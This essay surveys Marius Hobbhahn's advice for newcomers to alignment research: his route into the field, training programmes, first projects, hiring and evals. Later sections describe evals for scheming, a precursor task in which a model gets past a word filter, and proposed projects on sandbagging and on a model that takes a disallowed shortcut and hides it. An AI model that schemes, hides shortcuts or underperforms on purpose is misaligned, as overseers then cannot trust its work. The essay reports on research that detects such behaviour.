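# Marius Hobbhahn's advice for people new to alignment research

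## Hobbhahn's own route into alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, even very capable ones, pursue what their developers and users intend. The field is young, and no standard course of study leads into it. Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder and chief executive of the AI safety company Apollo Research, has been writing advice for newcomers since 2022. He was then a doctoral student in machine learning and still trying to enter the field himself. He tells newcomers to decide whether they want results or skills, to find out early whether an idea is any good, to finish small projects, and to choose deliberately what to work on. He bases this advice mostly on his own experience and what he has learned from colleagues and job applicants, so his career matters more here than an author's usually would.

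### The ways in

Someone who wants to do alignment research can go to a university (usually for a PhD), take a job at an AI company or a safety organisation, join a training programme, or work alone. In *Some advice on independent research* (November 2022), Hobbhahn counted academia, industry and independent research as the default options, and urged independent researchers to apply to training programmes as well.

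Each option lacks something, so a newcomer has to choose. A PhD comes with a supervisor and an income, but it takes years, and the supervisor may have no interest in alignment. A job at a safety organisation would be better on nearly every count, but is hard to get. Hobbhahn wrote a year later, in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), that there are "way more good applicants than positions". Programmes offer a mentor or a team, but only for weeks or months, on fixed dates, and to the people they admit. Anyone who can support themselves financially can work alone, but nobody will check their work unless they find someone to do it.

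Independent research usually means research done outside an employer or university group, funded by a grant or savings. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a researcher who lives this way on about $90,000 a year describes it as self-employment. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the term more loosely to include people who do research separately from their job, and arguably small groups who collaborate outside any institution. Only the looser definition fits Hobbhahn, who had a PhD position for most of the period and rarely worked alone.

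Upskilling is study and practice meant to improve one's abilities, with no aim of finding anything new. In practice it overlaps with research. Re-running a published experiment is upskilling if the person wants to learn the method and research if they doubt the result, though an observer might see no difference for the first month. Success is judged differently in each case, so Hobbhahn wants people to decide which they are doing before they start.

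### From Tübingen to Apollo Research

Hobbhahn earned degrees in cognitive science, computer science and machine learning at the University of Tübingen, and in 2020 began a PhD there with Philipp Hennig. His topic, according to the CV on his website, was making Bayesian machine learning fast and scalable. Bayesian methods estimate how uncertain a model's predictions are. This work had little bearing on alignment, and he has said that his later research plans were unrelated to the PhD.

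His first structured step into the field was the 2021/22 AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme in which beginners do AI safety projects in teams. Beth Barnes supervised his project, a survey about "reflection mechanisms" as a possible target for alignment. These are procedures by which a society might settle its moral disagreements. Hobbhahn, Barnes and Eric Landgrebe turned the survey into a paper for a 2022 safety workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

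By November 2022 he had done about a year of independent research alongside his PhD. In July 2022 a grantmaking team at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI among other things, awarded him $30,103 for nine months of this research. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, the team cited his record of posts on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site, and his membership of a highly selective German scholarship foundation. From June 2022 to April 2023 he was also a part-time research fellow at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI.

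He then looked for a job, and in late summer 2022 he listed five or six organisations. He gave himself a 5 to 20 percent chance at each and about a 50 percent chance of at least one offer, which is about right if the individual chances averaged 12 percent and were independent. He reached the final stage at several but received no offers. He had already written down a plan to do independent research and upskill if this happened, and had shown it to friends, so in November 2022 he announced a break from his PhD and six months of full-time safety research.

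He also took part in MATS (then known as SERI MATS), a full-time programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Evan Hubinger mentored him, and he worked on deceptive alignment, which is close to what he now calls scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. He wrote afterwards that he benefited a lot from MATS even though he already had experience of independent research. By then he had settled on detecting this kind of deception through experiments, and he started Apollo Research in May 2023 "because nobody worked on exactly the thing I found most important".

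Apollo builds evals, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do. It grew from 7 to 15 staff in about eight months. Apollo Research (2024) was fairly open about what went badly in the first year. Fundraising took up much of the leadership's time. The interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, tried to build a new framework and technique from scratch in about nine months, and learning whether any of it worked took longer than expected. Another project's initial goal was so ambitious that staff had to scale it back drastically. Hobbhahn warns beginners about these errors, and his own organisation made them even with full-time researchers and several funders.

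In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo argued that a non-profit would struggle to meet growing demand for its work, and it reserved board seats for directors who may put the mission ahead of other considerations (Apollo Research, 2026). Its research has since moved from evals for scheming towards a broader science of how scheming arises. On 30 September 2026 Hobbhahn testified at the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) hearing.

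### AI Safety Camp and MATS

Hobbhahn has been through both of the programmes that beginners most often ask about, and he compared them in January 2024, when AI Safety Camp was appealing for funding. The camp was running its ninth edition without funds, with 130 participants on 26 projects, and its organisers said they would have to stop unless donors came forward.

He supported the Camp. He had learned a good deal there, and it had influenced his decision to go deeper into the field. MATS had helped him more, which he thought unsurprising for a full-time, in-person programme. He judged the Camp less impactful than MATS, both in total and per participant, and expected its projects to be weaker because the participants were more junior. But he estimated that it was about 50 times cheaper. It was also online and part-time, so people could join without giving up a job or a degree, which made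 it especially good for people with little experience who wanted to test their fit. He said he had done no research on the matter beyond his own time there.

A commenter on the EA Forum objected to the factor of 50. The Camp's organisers had quoted a preliminary estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 for each new AI safety researcher the programme produced. The commenter pointed out that 50 times this would mean MATS was spending $600,000 to $1.5 million per new researcher, and asked whether Hobbhahn still thought the figure was right. As of February 2026, the forum's list of comments by Hobbhahn (username mariushobbhahn) contained no reply.

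Someone writing for the Camp answered with a guess at what he had meant. The Camp cost $600 to $3,000 per participant, and 50 times that is $30,000 to $150,000. The same person guessed that MATS spent around $50,000 per participant, including stipends, which is within that range.

That is probably the right reading, and it answers most of the objection. The cost per new researcher depends on both the cost per participant and the share of participants who become researchers because of the programme. If MATS spends $50,000 on each participant, it reaches $600,000 per new researcher only if that share is about 8 percent, and $1.5 million only if it is about 3 percent. If the share is half, the cost is $100,000 per new researcher, between three and eight times the Camp's figure. Nobody in the exchange knew the share for MATS, and it could be lower than the programme's reputation suggests. Hobbhahn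 thought MATS attracted people who were already more experienced and more certain of their path, and some of them would have become researchers anyway.

The Camp's figure is also uncertain. In Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin assumed about 100 participants a year, a yearly budget of either $60,000 or $300,000, and that 5 to 10 percent of participants became researchers. These assumptions give a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, and the organisers had quoted the two middle values, $12,000 and $30,000. The organisers had also commissioned the assessment, and both of Arb's directors were Camp alumni, which the report disclosed. The estimates are too rough to give a precise cost ratio between the two programmes, and they support little more than the conclusion that the Camp is far cheaper per new researcher.

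The Camp survived, and AI Safety Camp planned to host 40 projects in its eleventh edition, which would mean around 200 participants at the ninth edition's five people per project. It deliberately keeps its bar low. Linda Linsefors, one of the organisers at the time of the appeal, wrote that the Camp takes people whom MATS and similar programmes miss, and that some of them later get into MATS. The Camp can do this because it does not depend on well-known mentors. Anyone may apply to lead a project, and the leads do the work alongside their teams.

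MATS tries to match the strongest applicants with the strongest mentors, and whether an applicant gets a place depends heavily on the individual mentor. Neel Nanda, who selects his own MATS participants, said in a comment on Hobbhahn's 2023 post that he set applicants a ten-hour work task and accepted many who looked mediocre on paper. Beginners with little on their CVs may therefore have a better chance than the programme's prestige suggests. MATS now lists Hobbhahn among its mentors.

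### What one career can show

Hobbhahn roughly followed his own advice, and it worked. He tried a part-time programme first, published what he did, wrote down a fallback plan before he needed one, and moved towards the subject he cared about most. He went from his first team project to running a research organisation in under two years, although he was rejected from every job he applied for in between.

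Hobbhahn's success can't show how often his route works, because of survivorship bias. If a hundred people did what he did, the advice would look excellent if fifty of them ended up with research careers and like a gamble if only two did. In both cases, newcomers would be reading posts by one of the successes. People who spent their savings on six months of research and then returned to software engineering seldom write guides to the field, and fewer people would read them if they did.

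Hobbhahn's advice is less exposed to one form of survivorship bias than that of most successful people. He published the essay on independent research shortly after the rejections and about six months before Apollo existed, so he was not explaining his own success in hindsight. He also wrote it partly because he worried about bad experiences and thought that some people get almost nothing out of working independently. But survivorship bias also affects readers, who in 2026 take a 2022 post by a doctoral student seriously because of what the student did next.

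The Camp's figures come closest to a base rate. On Arb's assumptions, 90 to 95% of participants either do not become safety researchers or would have done so without the Camp. That is acceptable for a cheap programme meant to help people test their fit, since finding out that the work doesn't suit you is useful. But the testimony for the Camp is biased in the same way as the example of Hobbhahn's career. Lucius Bushnaq, who gave €5,000 to the appeal, said there was a good chance he would never have entered the field without the Camp, and he was by then a researcher at Apollo. Linsefors said many alumni had told her how useful the Camp had been, and she mentioned one participant who regretted joining. She was also unsure how well the most successful alumni would have done without it.

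The same doubt applies to Hobbhahn, who had many advantages before he took any of his own advice. He had two bachelor's degrees, a master's, a selective scholarship and a PhD position he could return to if the six months came to nothing. He told the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* that he learned many of the foundations for his current work at the university. In about two years he also had the Camp, a grant, Epoch and MATS, with Barnes and Hubinger as supervisors, and we can't tell from one case which of these mattered. I suspect the supervision mattered a good deal, and a newcomer who copies only the independent part of his route would be copying the part where he had the most help.

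## The advice on first projects

Two of Hobbhahn's posts from 2022 deal with a beginner's first months. *AI safety starter pack* (March) is for people who have not started yet and can spare a few hours a week. *Some advice on independent research* (November) is for people about to commit months of their time, and it is much more cautious. He seems to have written little for beginners lately. None of the posts he published on LessWrong between January 2025 and October 2026 has a title addressed to them.

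In the starter pack, Hobbhahn claims that two or three hours of study a week will give a person a good understanding of the AI safety landscape within a year, or within about three months if they already know machine learning. The slower route takes 100 to 150 hours in total, less than a month of full-time work. He wrote that his own biggest obstacles had been psychological. He had vaguely felt that he wasn't up to such an important task, or that he should start only when he could give it his full attention, so he kept putting it off. One reader replied that he had summarised all their hesitations.

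He suggested small steps, such as skimming forum headlines every day to build a habit, working with other people, and writing things up early, since even a good summary of a relevant paper is valuable. He recommended a low bar for applying for grants, because even a rejection provides feedback. He also thought the field was young enough to have plenty of easy problems left. But when a commenter asked where to find the small online projects he had mentioned, he answered that no official place for them existed yet and that people would mostly hear of them informally, so outsiders would probably have trouble finding them.

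### Who should work independently

By November Hobbhahn had talked to many people who were considering independent research, and he began the essay with an argument against it. Working alone requires a research agenda, a connected set of questions with reasons why answering them would help. Existing organisations will often want to hire someone who can construct a good one. If someone can't, their research will probably be poor, because they have no mentor to make sure they learn to plan their work and correct their mistakes. So it seems hardly anyone should do independent research.

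The argument only works if organisations have room for everyone who is good enough and already cover every promising topic. It also assumes that people want a full-time job wherever the organisation is. In reply, Hobbhahn listed situations in which assumptions like these are false. He thought the most obvious cases were master's and PhD students who already have research skills and do a safety project of less than a year beside their main work, as he had done. Others have an agenda that no institution is pursuing, and can work on it alone if they convince a funder. His example was John Wentworth, and he thought Neel Nanda was on a similar path. He advised people like them to become mentors eventually, since an agenda that is new and good enough to fund is probably worth more than one person's time.

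Some people don't want a full-time job, or want to live in a particular place. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, commented that his reason was that he didn't want to move to a different city, and few of the organisations that might have hired him accepted remote workers.

Hobbhahn's list also includes people who can't find a position because there are too few, and many newcomers will think this describes them. This is the weakest case for working alone, because a shortage of jobs explains why a good researcher might not have one but doesn't make an unprepared person better at research. Applicants also seldom learn from a rejection how close they came. Hobbhahn worried that independent research would become the standard answer whenever organisations were full, and that it would waste talent and put people off the field. For someone with several rejections and no finished research, his reasoning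 favours upskilling.

### Results or skills

Hobbhahn thinks the most important question to settle before starting is how much time to spend on research and how much on upskilling. People he advised who were considering independent research often realised during the conversation that they mainly wanted to understand and replicate existing work. For people who want to upskill, he suggested working through a curriculum, such as Jacob Hilton's or Gabriel Mukobi's, alone or with others.

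A commenter called Jozdien agreed, and described having skipped this step. Jozdien had tried to produce something entirely original without enough context to know what was new or which parts of the problem were likely to be hard. The attempt was discouraging, and Jozdien put off doing more for a long time. But Jozdien also learned a lot from feedback on the mistakes, and only afterwards began to think about what seemed the hard part of alignment, so the story doesn't count entirely against starting with research. Expecting early success seems to have done more harm than the attempt itself.

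Replication avoids much of this problem. Hobbhahn had heard people rank original research above replication, and he firmly disagreed. Unlike someone working on an original question, a beginner who replicates an experiment can check their result against a published one, so they can tell fairly quickly when something has gone wrong. If the numbers don't match, either their code has a mistake or the original result is less solid than it looked, and it is useful to know which.

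Hobbhahn thinks it is often most effective to alternate messily between skimming papers and working on the project. Some people instead want to understand all the previous work on a topic before they start, or feel they must finish every paper they open. He thinks the right mix of reading and project work varies too much between projects for a general rule.

Roman Leventov suggested adding distillation to the advice on upskilling, meaning summarising and explaining existing ideas and connecting them with others. He thought the field needed this because there were too many ideas per researcher and too little contact with academia. He also argued that people retain almost nothing of what they read unless they write it down. Upskilling otherwise leaves a beginner with nothing to show anyone, whereas a more experienced person can check a clear explanation of a difficult paper and an employer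 can read it.

Hobbhahn gave an example of a suitable first project in *Marius' alignment agenda*, an undated document about understanding how neural networks learn. The project was to apply every available interpretability method to a network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Such networks are small enough to retrain in minutes on an ordinary computer, so mistakes are quick to fix. He later added a note that readers shouldn't assume he still stands behind everything in the document, since he had moved on to a more specific agenda at Apollo.

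### How a grant shrinks

In the November essay Hobbhahn also guessed at the typical course of an independent project. Someone excited about alignment has an idea and writes a proposal. A funder with general knowledge of the field finds it plausible and approves the grant. The researcher makes some progress, then runs into obstacles that are larger than they first seemed, and reduces the scope to get around them. The smaller project is still too ambitious, so they work on a subquestion instead. By then the grant is nearly over, and they publish an unfinished write-up. Readers respond kindly, but the researcher is dissatisfied and moves on to other things.

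Hobbhahn had no figures on how often this happens, but it is easy to believe because nobody in the story does anything foolish. The funder correctly judged that the idea was plausible, but nobody checked whether one person could do the hardest part in the time available, and the researcher learned this only on reaching it. Hobbhahn's own explanation is that almost everything that would improve such a project requires the researcher to take the initiative, and that newcomers often don't realise they can.

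Hobbhahn recommends writing a plan of two or three pages before doing anything else. It should cover the goal, the concrete steps, the relation to other research and the theory of change, meaning how the project's result should lead to a good outcome in the world. The newcomer then asks a more senior researcher to look at it. Because senior people are busy, he suggests asking only whether the project is worthwhile and feasible for an independent researcher. People who share an idea too early get comments they could have thought of themselves, while those who wait too long may have wasted weeks on a plan that an experienced reader would have rejected.

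Newcomers also have to find collaborators themselves, because most researchers don't advertise what they are working on. A collaboration can be as little as a short monthly call. Newcomers still hear much the same advice. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) drew mostly on conversations at an effective altruism conference in Oxford that September and summed up the advice as "Do things. Ideally with other people." In Madeleine L's account, working with others matters because newcomers need to update their views as fast as possible.

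Hobbhahn also wants people to decide at the start that they will publish a post answering their research question, even if the answer is that they tried several things and nothing worked. He contrasts this with a purely exploratory attitude, in which people see no reason to plan because anything might happen. A finished post also serves as a qualification for independent researchers, who, unlike students with their degrees, get nothing by default and have to "make the certificate" themselves. He suggests that someone who plans to work alone for six months and then apply for jobs should aim to show that they understand the frontier of their area and can contribute to it.

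### When to stop

Good projects run into obstacles too, so researchers need some way to decide whether to continue. A supervisor might urge a student to drop a project, but people who work alone have to decide for themselves, and Hobbhahn thinks they usually quit too late. He uses a question common in grantmaking: "how likely would exploring this avenue further change your final decision?" If someone is nearly certain to drop a project whatever the next month's work shows, they should drop it now, regardless of how much time they have already spent on it.

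This test measures information gain, which is how much a piece of work changes someone's beliefs or next steps. Hobbhahn doesn't use the term in either post, and the general principle that beginners should seek information early is an inference from this test and his advice on feedback.

The test, as he states it, doesn't account for the stakes. If another week of work has a one in ten chance of changing the decision, it is worth doing only if the change would be worth more than ten weeks of work. The test also suits grantmakers better than beginners, because grantmakers judge other people's projects and have seen many of them, while beginners have to judge their own with little idea of how often such projects recover. Work on a project that will fail can still teach something, so a person who is upskilling may have good reason to continue where someone who wants results should stop.

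Hobbhahn wrote that he often knows early on that a project wouldn't be worth it even if it succeeded. A researcher can reach that conclusion by looking carefully at the theory of change, without running experiments. Finding out whether a project *can* succeed is harder. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had treated this problem more formally in *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), which Hobbhahn's essay does not mention.

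On projects where every part has to work, Steinhardt used to start with the easiest parts. When the hard part proved impossible, most of the earlier work was wasted. The shrinking grant follows the same pattern. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right either, because it may take a very long time. His rule is to start with whatever gives the most information per unit of time.

In one of his examples, task A takes 12 hours and has a 90 percent chance of success, and task B takes 2 hours and has a 65 percent chance. If A comes first, there is a 10 percent chance that it fails and the researcher can skip B, which saves 0.2 hours on average. If B comes first, there is a 35 percent chance that it fails and the researcher can skip A, which saves 4.2 hours on average, so B should come first.

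With many tasks there are too many possible orders to compare, so Steinhardt also calculates a failure rate for each task, −ln(p)/T, where p is the probability of success and T is the time the task takes, and starts with the highest rate. In the example this is about 0.22 per hour for B and 0.009 for A. The two methods can disagree when the choice is close. Given a 30-minute task with a 90 percent chance of success and a 4-hour task with a 40 percent chance, starting with the short task saves more time on average, but the long task has a slightly higher failure rate. The methods differ because the time-saved calculation is for cases where people learn of a failure only at the end of a task, while the failure rate is for cases where they can notice it at any point.

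Steinhardt gains more from quick tests than from doing tasks in the right order. Before preparing a large dataset, a researcher can download a few thousand examples and look through some by hand. If one component of a system is hard to build, they can first put in a fake version that cheats, for example by looking up the correct answers. If the system still performs badly, there is no point in building the real component.

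He made little progress for over a year before he adopted this approach, and afterwards completed a project every four months on average. He says other changes contributed, and this is again one person's experience. The idea has also spread to teaching. *Week 8*, the last session of a course by MAIA, an AI safety student group at MIT, lists Steinhardt's essay as recommended reading and includes "prioritizing for information gain" and designing fast experimental loops among its learning objectives.

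Steinhardt and Hobbhahn differ about negative results. Steinhardt is far less keen than most people on publishing them unless the author has found out what caused the failure. He argues that a failed experiment may cover only 0.1 percent of the ways to carry out an idea, so it is weak evidence against the idea. Hobbhahn would accept a post that simply lists what didn't work, because he cares about getting the researcher to finish, and writing such a post can achieve that even if readers learn little from it. A beginner with a few days left at the end should probably spend them finding out why the method failed, which would satisfy both.

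### What a pilot project is worth

An example with invented numbers gives a rough sense of how much a newcomer gains from testing ideas quickly, which neither Hobbhahn nor Steinhardt calculates. Suppose a person has 12 weeks, one idea in five is workable, and a full attempt takes 6 weeks whether or not it succeeds. They could make two full attempts, with a 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Or they could spend a week on a pilot for each of six ideas and use the other six weeks for a full attempt at one that passed. If the pilots are always right, this plan succeeds whenever at least one of the six ideas is workable, which has a 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74 percent chance.

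Real pilots go wrong in both directions. They miss workable ideas, and they let bad ones through.

| Plan for the 12 weeks | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Two full attempts, no pilots | 36% |
| Six pilots that make no mistakes | 74% |
| Six pilots that pass one bad idea in ten | 61% |
| Six pilots that miss half the workable ideas | 47% |
| Six pilots that do both | 39% |

If pilots never pass a bad idea, they improve the chance of success only when they detect more than about 36 percent of the workable ones. (The success rate without pilots is also about 36 percent, but this is a coincidence.) These figures assume that the person gives up when no idea passes. If the person instead spends the remaining six weeks on a seventh, untested idea, pilots that miss half the workable ideas give a 57 percent chance of success, and the break-even detection rate falls to about 18 percent.

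Stopping early brings a similar gain. Suppose the person runs no pilots but recognises a bad idea after three weeks and drops it. They then have time for up to three attempts, and their chance of success rises from 36 to 49 percent. If they recognise one after two weeks, they have time for four attempts, and the chance rises to 59 percent. So someone who applies Hobbhahn's stopping test well can do better than someone who runs mediocre pilots.

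The example overstates the benefit of pilots because it assumes that the six ideas fail independently. If they all succeed or fail together, both plans succeed only 20 percent of the time. A beginner's ideas are likely to be related, since they often come from the same few papers. Steinhardt once spent months on different approaches to a problem before he realised that they were all failing for the same reason, although he had the data to see this within a couple of weeks.

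Beginners also run worse pilot experiments. Someone who needs most of the week to get another person's code running will often conclude that an idea doesn't work when the fault is in their own setup. This is a practical reason to start with a replication, and to show the plan to an experienced researcher before spending weeks on it. Like a pilot, the researcher's opinion is an early test of the idea, and asking for it takes only a short document and a friendly message.

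## Later posts on hiring, choosing an agenda and automating research

Hobbhahn wrote his 2022 advice while looking for work. By November 2023, when he published *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, he was hiring for Apollo Research and had run perhaps 70 to 100 interviews that year. He still told newcomers to do projects and finish them, and he could now explain what an employer learns from a finished one.

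### What employers look for

Hobbhahn wrote that one of the things employers most want to know is whether a candidate has already done good work very close to the job. He imagined two applicants for an interpretability position. Both have a decent machine-learning background and good project ideas, but one has also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code and a report. Hobbhahn thought those three months made a huge difference, even though both applicants had already spent about five years in education. The employer can judge the second applicant's skill directly, and that applicant will need less time to become useful. Finishing the project and then applying to do more of the same work also suggests persistence and enjoyment. People who approached Hobbhahn about jobs or projects almost always mentioned one of his public blog posts.

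He thought applicants overrated the alternatives, such as practising Leetcode programming puzzles, networking, or joining many projects without contributing much. He wrote that a well-chosen question quickly reveals the limits of someone's expertise, and that it is very hard to pass for a good machine-learning engineer for an hour.

Hobbhahn concluded that hiring in the field was mostly meritocratic, but his evidence is thin. When he felt an interview had gone badly, a rejection soon followed, and when he learned who had got the job, he always thought the organisation had chosen correctly. This shows that he and the interviewers agreed about his performance, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done the work, which nobody gets to observe.

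Hobbhahn also softened his advice on rejections after Neel Nanda objected to it. He had written that rejection without an interview means "You clearly aren't there yet", and that the applicant should build skills for about six months. Nanda replied that CV screening is very noisy and that six months of upskilling may produce nothing that shows up on a CV. Hobbhahn changed the wording to "You might not be there yet". Nanda suggested asking a friend with hiring experience to look at the application, which is a much quicker first step than six months of study.

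Applicants learn more in the later stages of a hiring process. Hobbhahn found that organisations' public writing was three to six months behind their current work, so an interview was often the best way to learn what they were doing. In one final interview he couldn't answer detailed questions about the alignment problem. He knew at once that he would be rejected, but thinking about the questions afterwards changed his research agenda.

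The post's advice on planning seems to contradict the 2022 essay, in which Hobbhahn told people to write a plan and show it to someone senior first. In the later post, he told them to start "hacking away" without reading everything or asking anyone's permission, and to read the related papers later if they enjoyed the work. He had several times been convinced that he should go in a certain direction, started a project, and quickly found that he didn't enjoy it or wasn't good enough at it. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the first applies to months on a grant and the second to a few days of trying something out, though Hobbhahn doesn't make that distinction himself.

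### Starting without an agenda

Two months earlier, in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (September 2023), Hobbhahn had argued that a new organisation could start without a great research agenda. This relaxed his 2022 view that working alone requires an agenda. The founders could spend a year or so replicating other people's work, extending existing agendas, or taking on projects that established organisations wanted to outsource, and they would develop their own ideas in time. He suggested that two to five people try this for half a year and disband if it didn't work.

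He had also become less keen on independent research, which he called a "band-aid". People with families or established careers rarely accept the risk, and many people work better in a team. He suspected, from anecdotes only, that women disliked the option more than men did. He estimated that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places. The low figure counts people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the high figure counts those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. He based both figures on his impressions of who was being rejected, and said the post was biased because he had just founded an organisation.

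One reader objected that Hobbhahn had left out a third option, spending the time on understanding the problem more deeply and forming new approaches. If every new group extends existing work, nobody will take up the topics that work leaves out. This is a good objection to a plan for founding organisations, but it matters less for a beginner, who replicates an experiment mainly to learn how to run one.

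Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at the funder Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research, also replied to the post. Open Philanthropy had a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's career transition or PhD. A newcomer without an agenda was therefore more likely to get money to learn than to start an organisation.

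### Evals as a way in

From 2024 Hobbhahn recommended his own field, evals, to beginners. He led the writing of Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024), which describes evals as easier to enter than many other fields because they require less background knowledge. An evals project alternates between conceptual work and execution. The conceptual work includes deciding what to measure and which experiment would be good evidence, and execution includes writing the code, running the models and reporting the results. Many open questions were still conceptually simple, so most of the progress came from doing fairly easy tasks quickly. In a comment in November 2024 he again wrote that progress was limited by simple experiments and fast iteration, which many people could do.

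The guide's advice for a first project is "Just measure something and iterate". The beginner picks a property of AI models that interests them, plays with a model until they find a crude way to measure it, turns this into a proper test, looks for weaknesses and repeats. Another option in the guide is to learn general skills first, but Hobbhahn added under his own name that he strongly recommended a hands-on project, because people who lack a core skill will find out and can then learn it. In 2022 he had wanted people to decide between research and upskilling before they started, but for evals he seems to have thought a small project could serve as both.

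By October 2024 Hobbhahn had qualified his advice to start without reading. He and Scheurer wrote in *An opinionated evals reading list* that you can make a lot of progress by tinkering, but that other people's papers had saved Apollo many months of work.

The 2022 starter pack left beginners to learn about small projects by word of mouth. In *Which evals resources would be good* (November 2024), Hobbhahn proposed a public list of projects as part of a serious effort to build a bigger field. More than 20 experts contributed over four months, and he announced the result in March 2025 in *100 concrete projects and open problems in evals*. The list, *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, gives a difficulty and a time estimate for most projects.

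One project is to improve an existing benchmark, which is estimated to take two days to a month. The beginner reads its questions closely and notes the faults, such as wrong labels or questions that test the wrong thing. They write a scale from 1 to 10 with an example for each score, have a language model rate every question, and check by hand some of the highest-rated, some of the lowest-rated and a random sample. Once the ratings look right, they use the model to write better questions.

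Another project, estimated to take two to ten days, tests whether models do what they say they would do. It starts from an existing set of questions about, for instance, a model's inclination to seek power. The beginner rewrites a few of the questions as small tasks in which the model can act, then gives these to a language model as examples for converting the rest. They then compare the model's answers with its actions, both across the whole set and by running single question-and-task pairs 100 times.

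A harder project, estimated at a month, is to build a realistic demonstration of scheming. The researcher gives the model an ordinary software task with a tempting shortcut that the user wouldn't approve of, then watches whether the model takes the shortcut and hides it. Hobbhahn wasn't sure this was possible with the models of the time. He wrote that a post reporting three months of failed attempts would also be useful, as evidence that current alignment methods work decently well. This is a better case for publishing a negative result than the one he made in 2022, because readers would learn something from the failure itself.

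Low barriers to entry also make it easier to produce weak work. According to *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, the quality of evals is likely to vary as widely as that of other science, and people who don't know what action their eval should lead to would often do better to work that out first. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the researcher José Hernández-Orallo complained about researchers who try a prompt, get a striking response and publish it as a discovery. He wanted to know how likely the behaviour is, under what conditions it occurs, and what mechanism produces it. A beginner who stops at the crude first measurement in Apollo's recipe will produce the kind of result he criticised.

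### A test of Apollo's own evals

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power*, which Hobbhahn published in July 2025, compares two sets of Apollo's evals. Apollo built the first set in May 2024 as "precursor" evals for scheming. Evaluators often build precursor evals to measure abilities that a model would need before it could do something dangerous, so that decision-makers get a warning in time. Apollo's covered a model's reasoning about itself and about what other people know. The second set, which Apollo published in December 2024, tested for scheming more directly by giving models goals that conflicted with those of their developers or users.

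The researchers ran 22 models 100 times on each eval, at three levels of difficulty. In one precursor task, the model has to write an email containing a word that a filter blocks. In the easy version, the instructions mention the filter and give the location of the list of forbidden words. The hard version gives no hint, so the model has to detect that something is changing its output.

For a useful warning, the researchers needed a precursor threshold and a scheming threshold such that no model scoring below the first scored above the second. They tried a 10 by 10 grid of thresholds at each difficulty. Some pairs missed few models, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high, at 0.85 for instance, that hardly any model could reach it. Precursor scores were also poor linear predictors of scheming scores. The easy versions had some predictive value, while the hard versions had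 none or were misleading. The researchers thought the hard tasks depended too much on a single odd insight that even very capable models miss. They judged the precursor scores clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions.

Part of the reason may be that the two sets measured different things. Precursor scores correlated at 0.816 with a general measure of model capability, and scheming scores at only 0.412. Squaring these correlations shows that general capability accounts for about two thirds of the variation in precursor scores and a sixth of the variation in scheming scores. Apollo Research noted that the scheming evals mix what a model can do with what it tends to do, and a test of ability alone would miss those tendencies. With only 22 models, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to pass the usual test of significance, so the scheming correlation falls just short.

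The researchers called the note less rigorous than a paper and warned against drawing broad conclusions from it. They recommended measuring a capability directly wherever possible. The note is also a good model for a newcomer's project, since the March list includes testing whether cheap evals predict expensive ones, which is estimated to take one to four weeks.

### When the agenda moves

In January 2026, Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* set out a plan to study which causes of scheming will weaken and which will grow as developers train larger models. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* explicitly ranked evals as the second priority, because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." Apollo was still hiring people to design and run them.

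The announcement came 14 months after the project list, which Hobbhahn had offered partly as a source of starting points for PhD students. A student who began with a topic from the list in autumn 2025 would have been in their first year when Apollo changed its priorities. Someone who spent three weeks on a project would have lost very little. The change is therefore a reason to start with short projects and to ask an organisation what it is working on now before spending months preparing to join it.

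Much of what people learn from evals carries over to other research. Teun van der Weij appears in the March 2025 list as a contact for projects on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. He now leads Apollo's work on how models come to seek reward during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. He is only one example, and he changed topics with colleagues around him, which is easier than doing it alone.

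However, the new work is harder to enter. A beginner can do many evals projects by sending prompts to an existing model, while the mentoring stream described in MATS's *Apollo Research* involves training models and running many reinforcement-learning experiments. Applicants should be extremely fast at empirical work and have led at least one research project, as first author or equal contributor. Evals projects can still provide that experience, but applicants who have only worked with prompts now have more to learn.

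Hobbhahn's 2023 post offers a useful test, "Would I do this work if nobody cared?" He had found that status, money and fashion kept him motivated for a few months at most. Someone who studies evals to learn whether models deceive people can pursue that question with another method, but someone who chose evals because Apollo was hiring for them has less reason to continue when the vacancies change.

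### What automation does to a first project

In April 2025 Hobbhahn published *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, and a year later he called for $100 million grants to fund this automation. He expected AI to first take over tasks with a clear structure, a clear objective and good feedback, such as evals and red teaming (deliberately searching for ways to make a model misbehave). Threat modelling (working out how an AI system could cause harm) and interpretability research that depends on new insights would come later. He wanted researchers to build pipelines right away so that they could plug in better models as these arrived.

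These criteria create a difficulty for his proposal, because research that makes AI more capable usually has even clearer numbers to improve, so the same agents may speed it up sooner. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, agrees that empirical research is easier to automate than conceptual research, where progress is hard to verify. But he doesn't think speeding up the automation of empirical alignment research is a priority, because it needs largely the same abilities as automated capabilities research, which developers are already on course to build. He would put more effort into what complements it, such as better specifications of what to measure. Hobbhahn's case is stronger for things that general-purpose agents won't provide, such as safety datasets and test environments.

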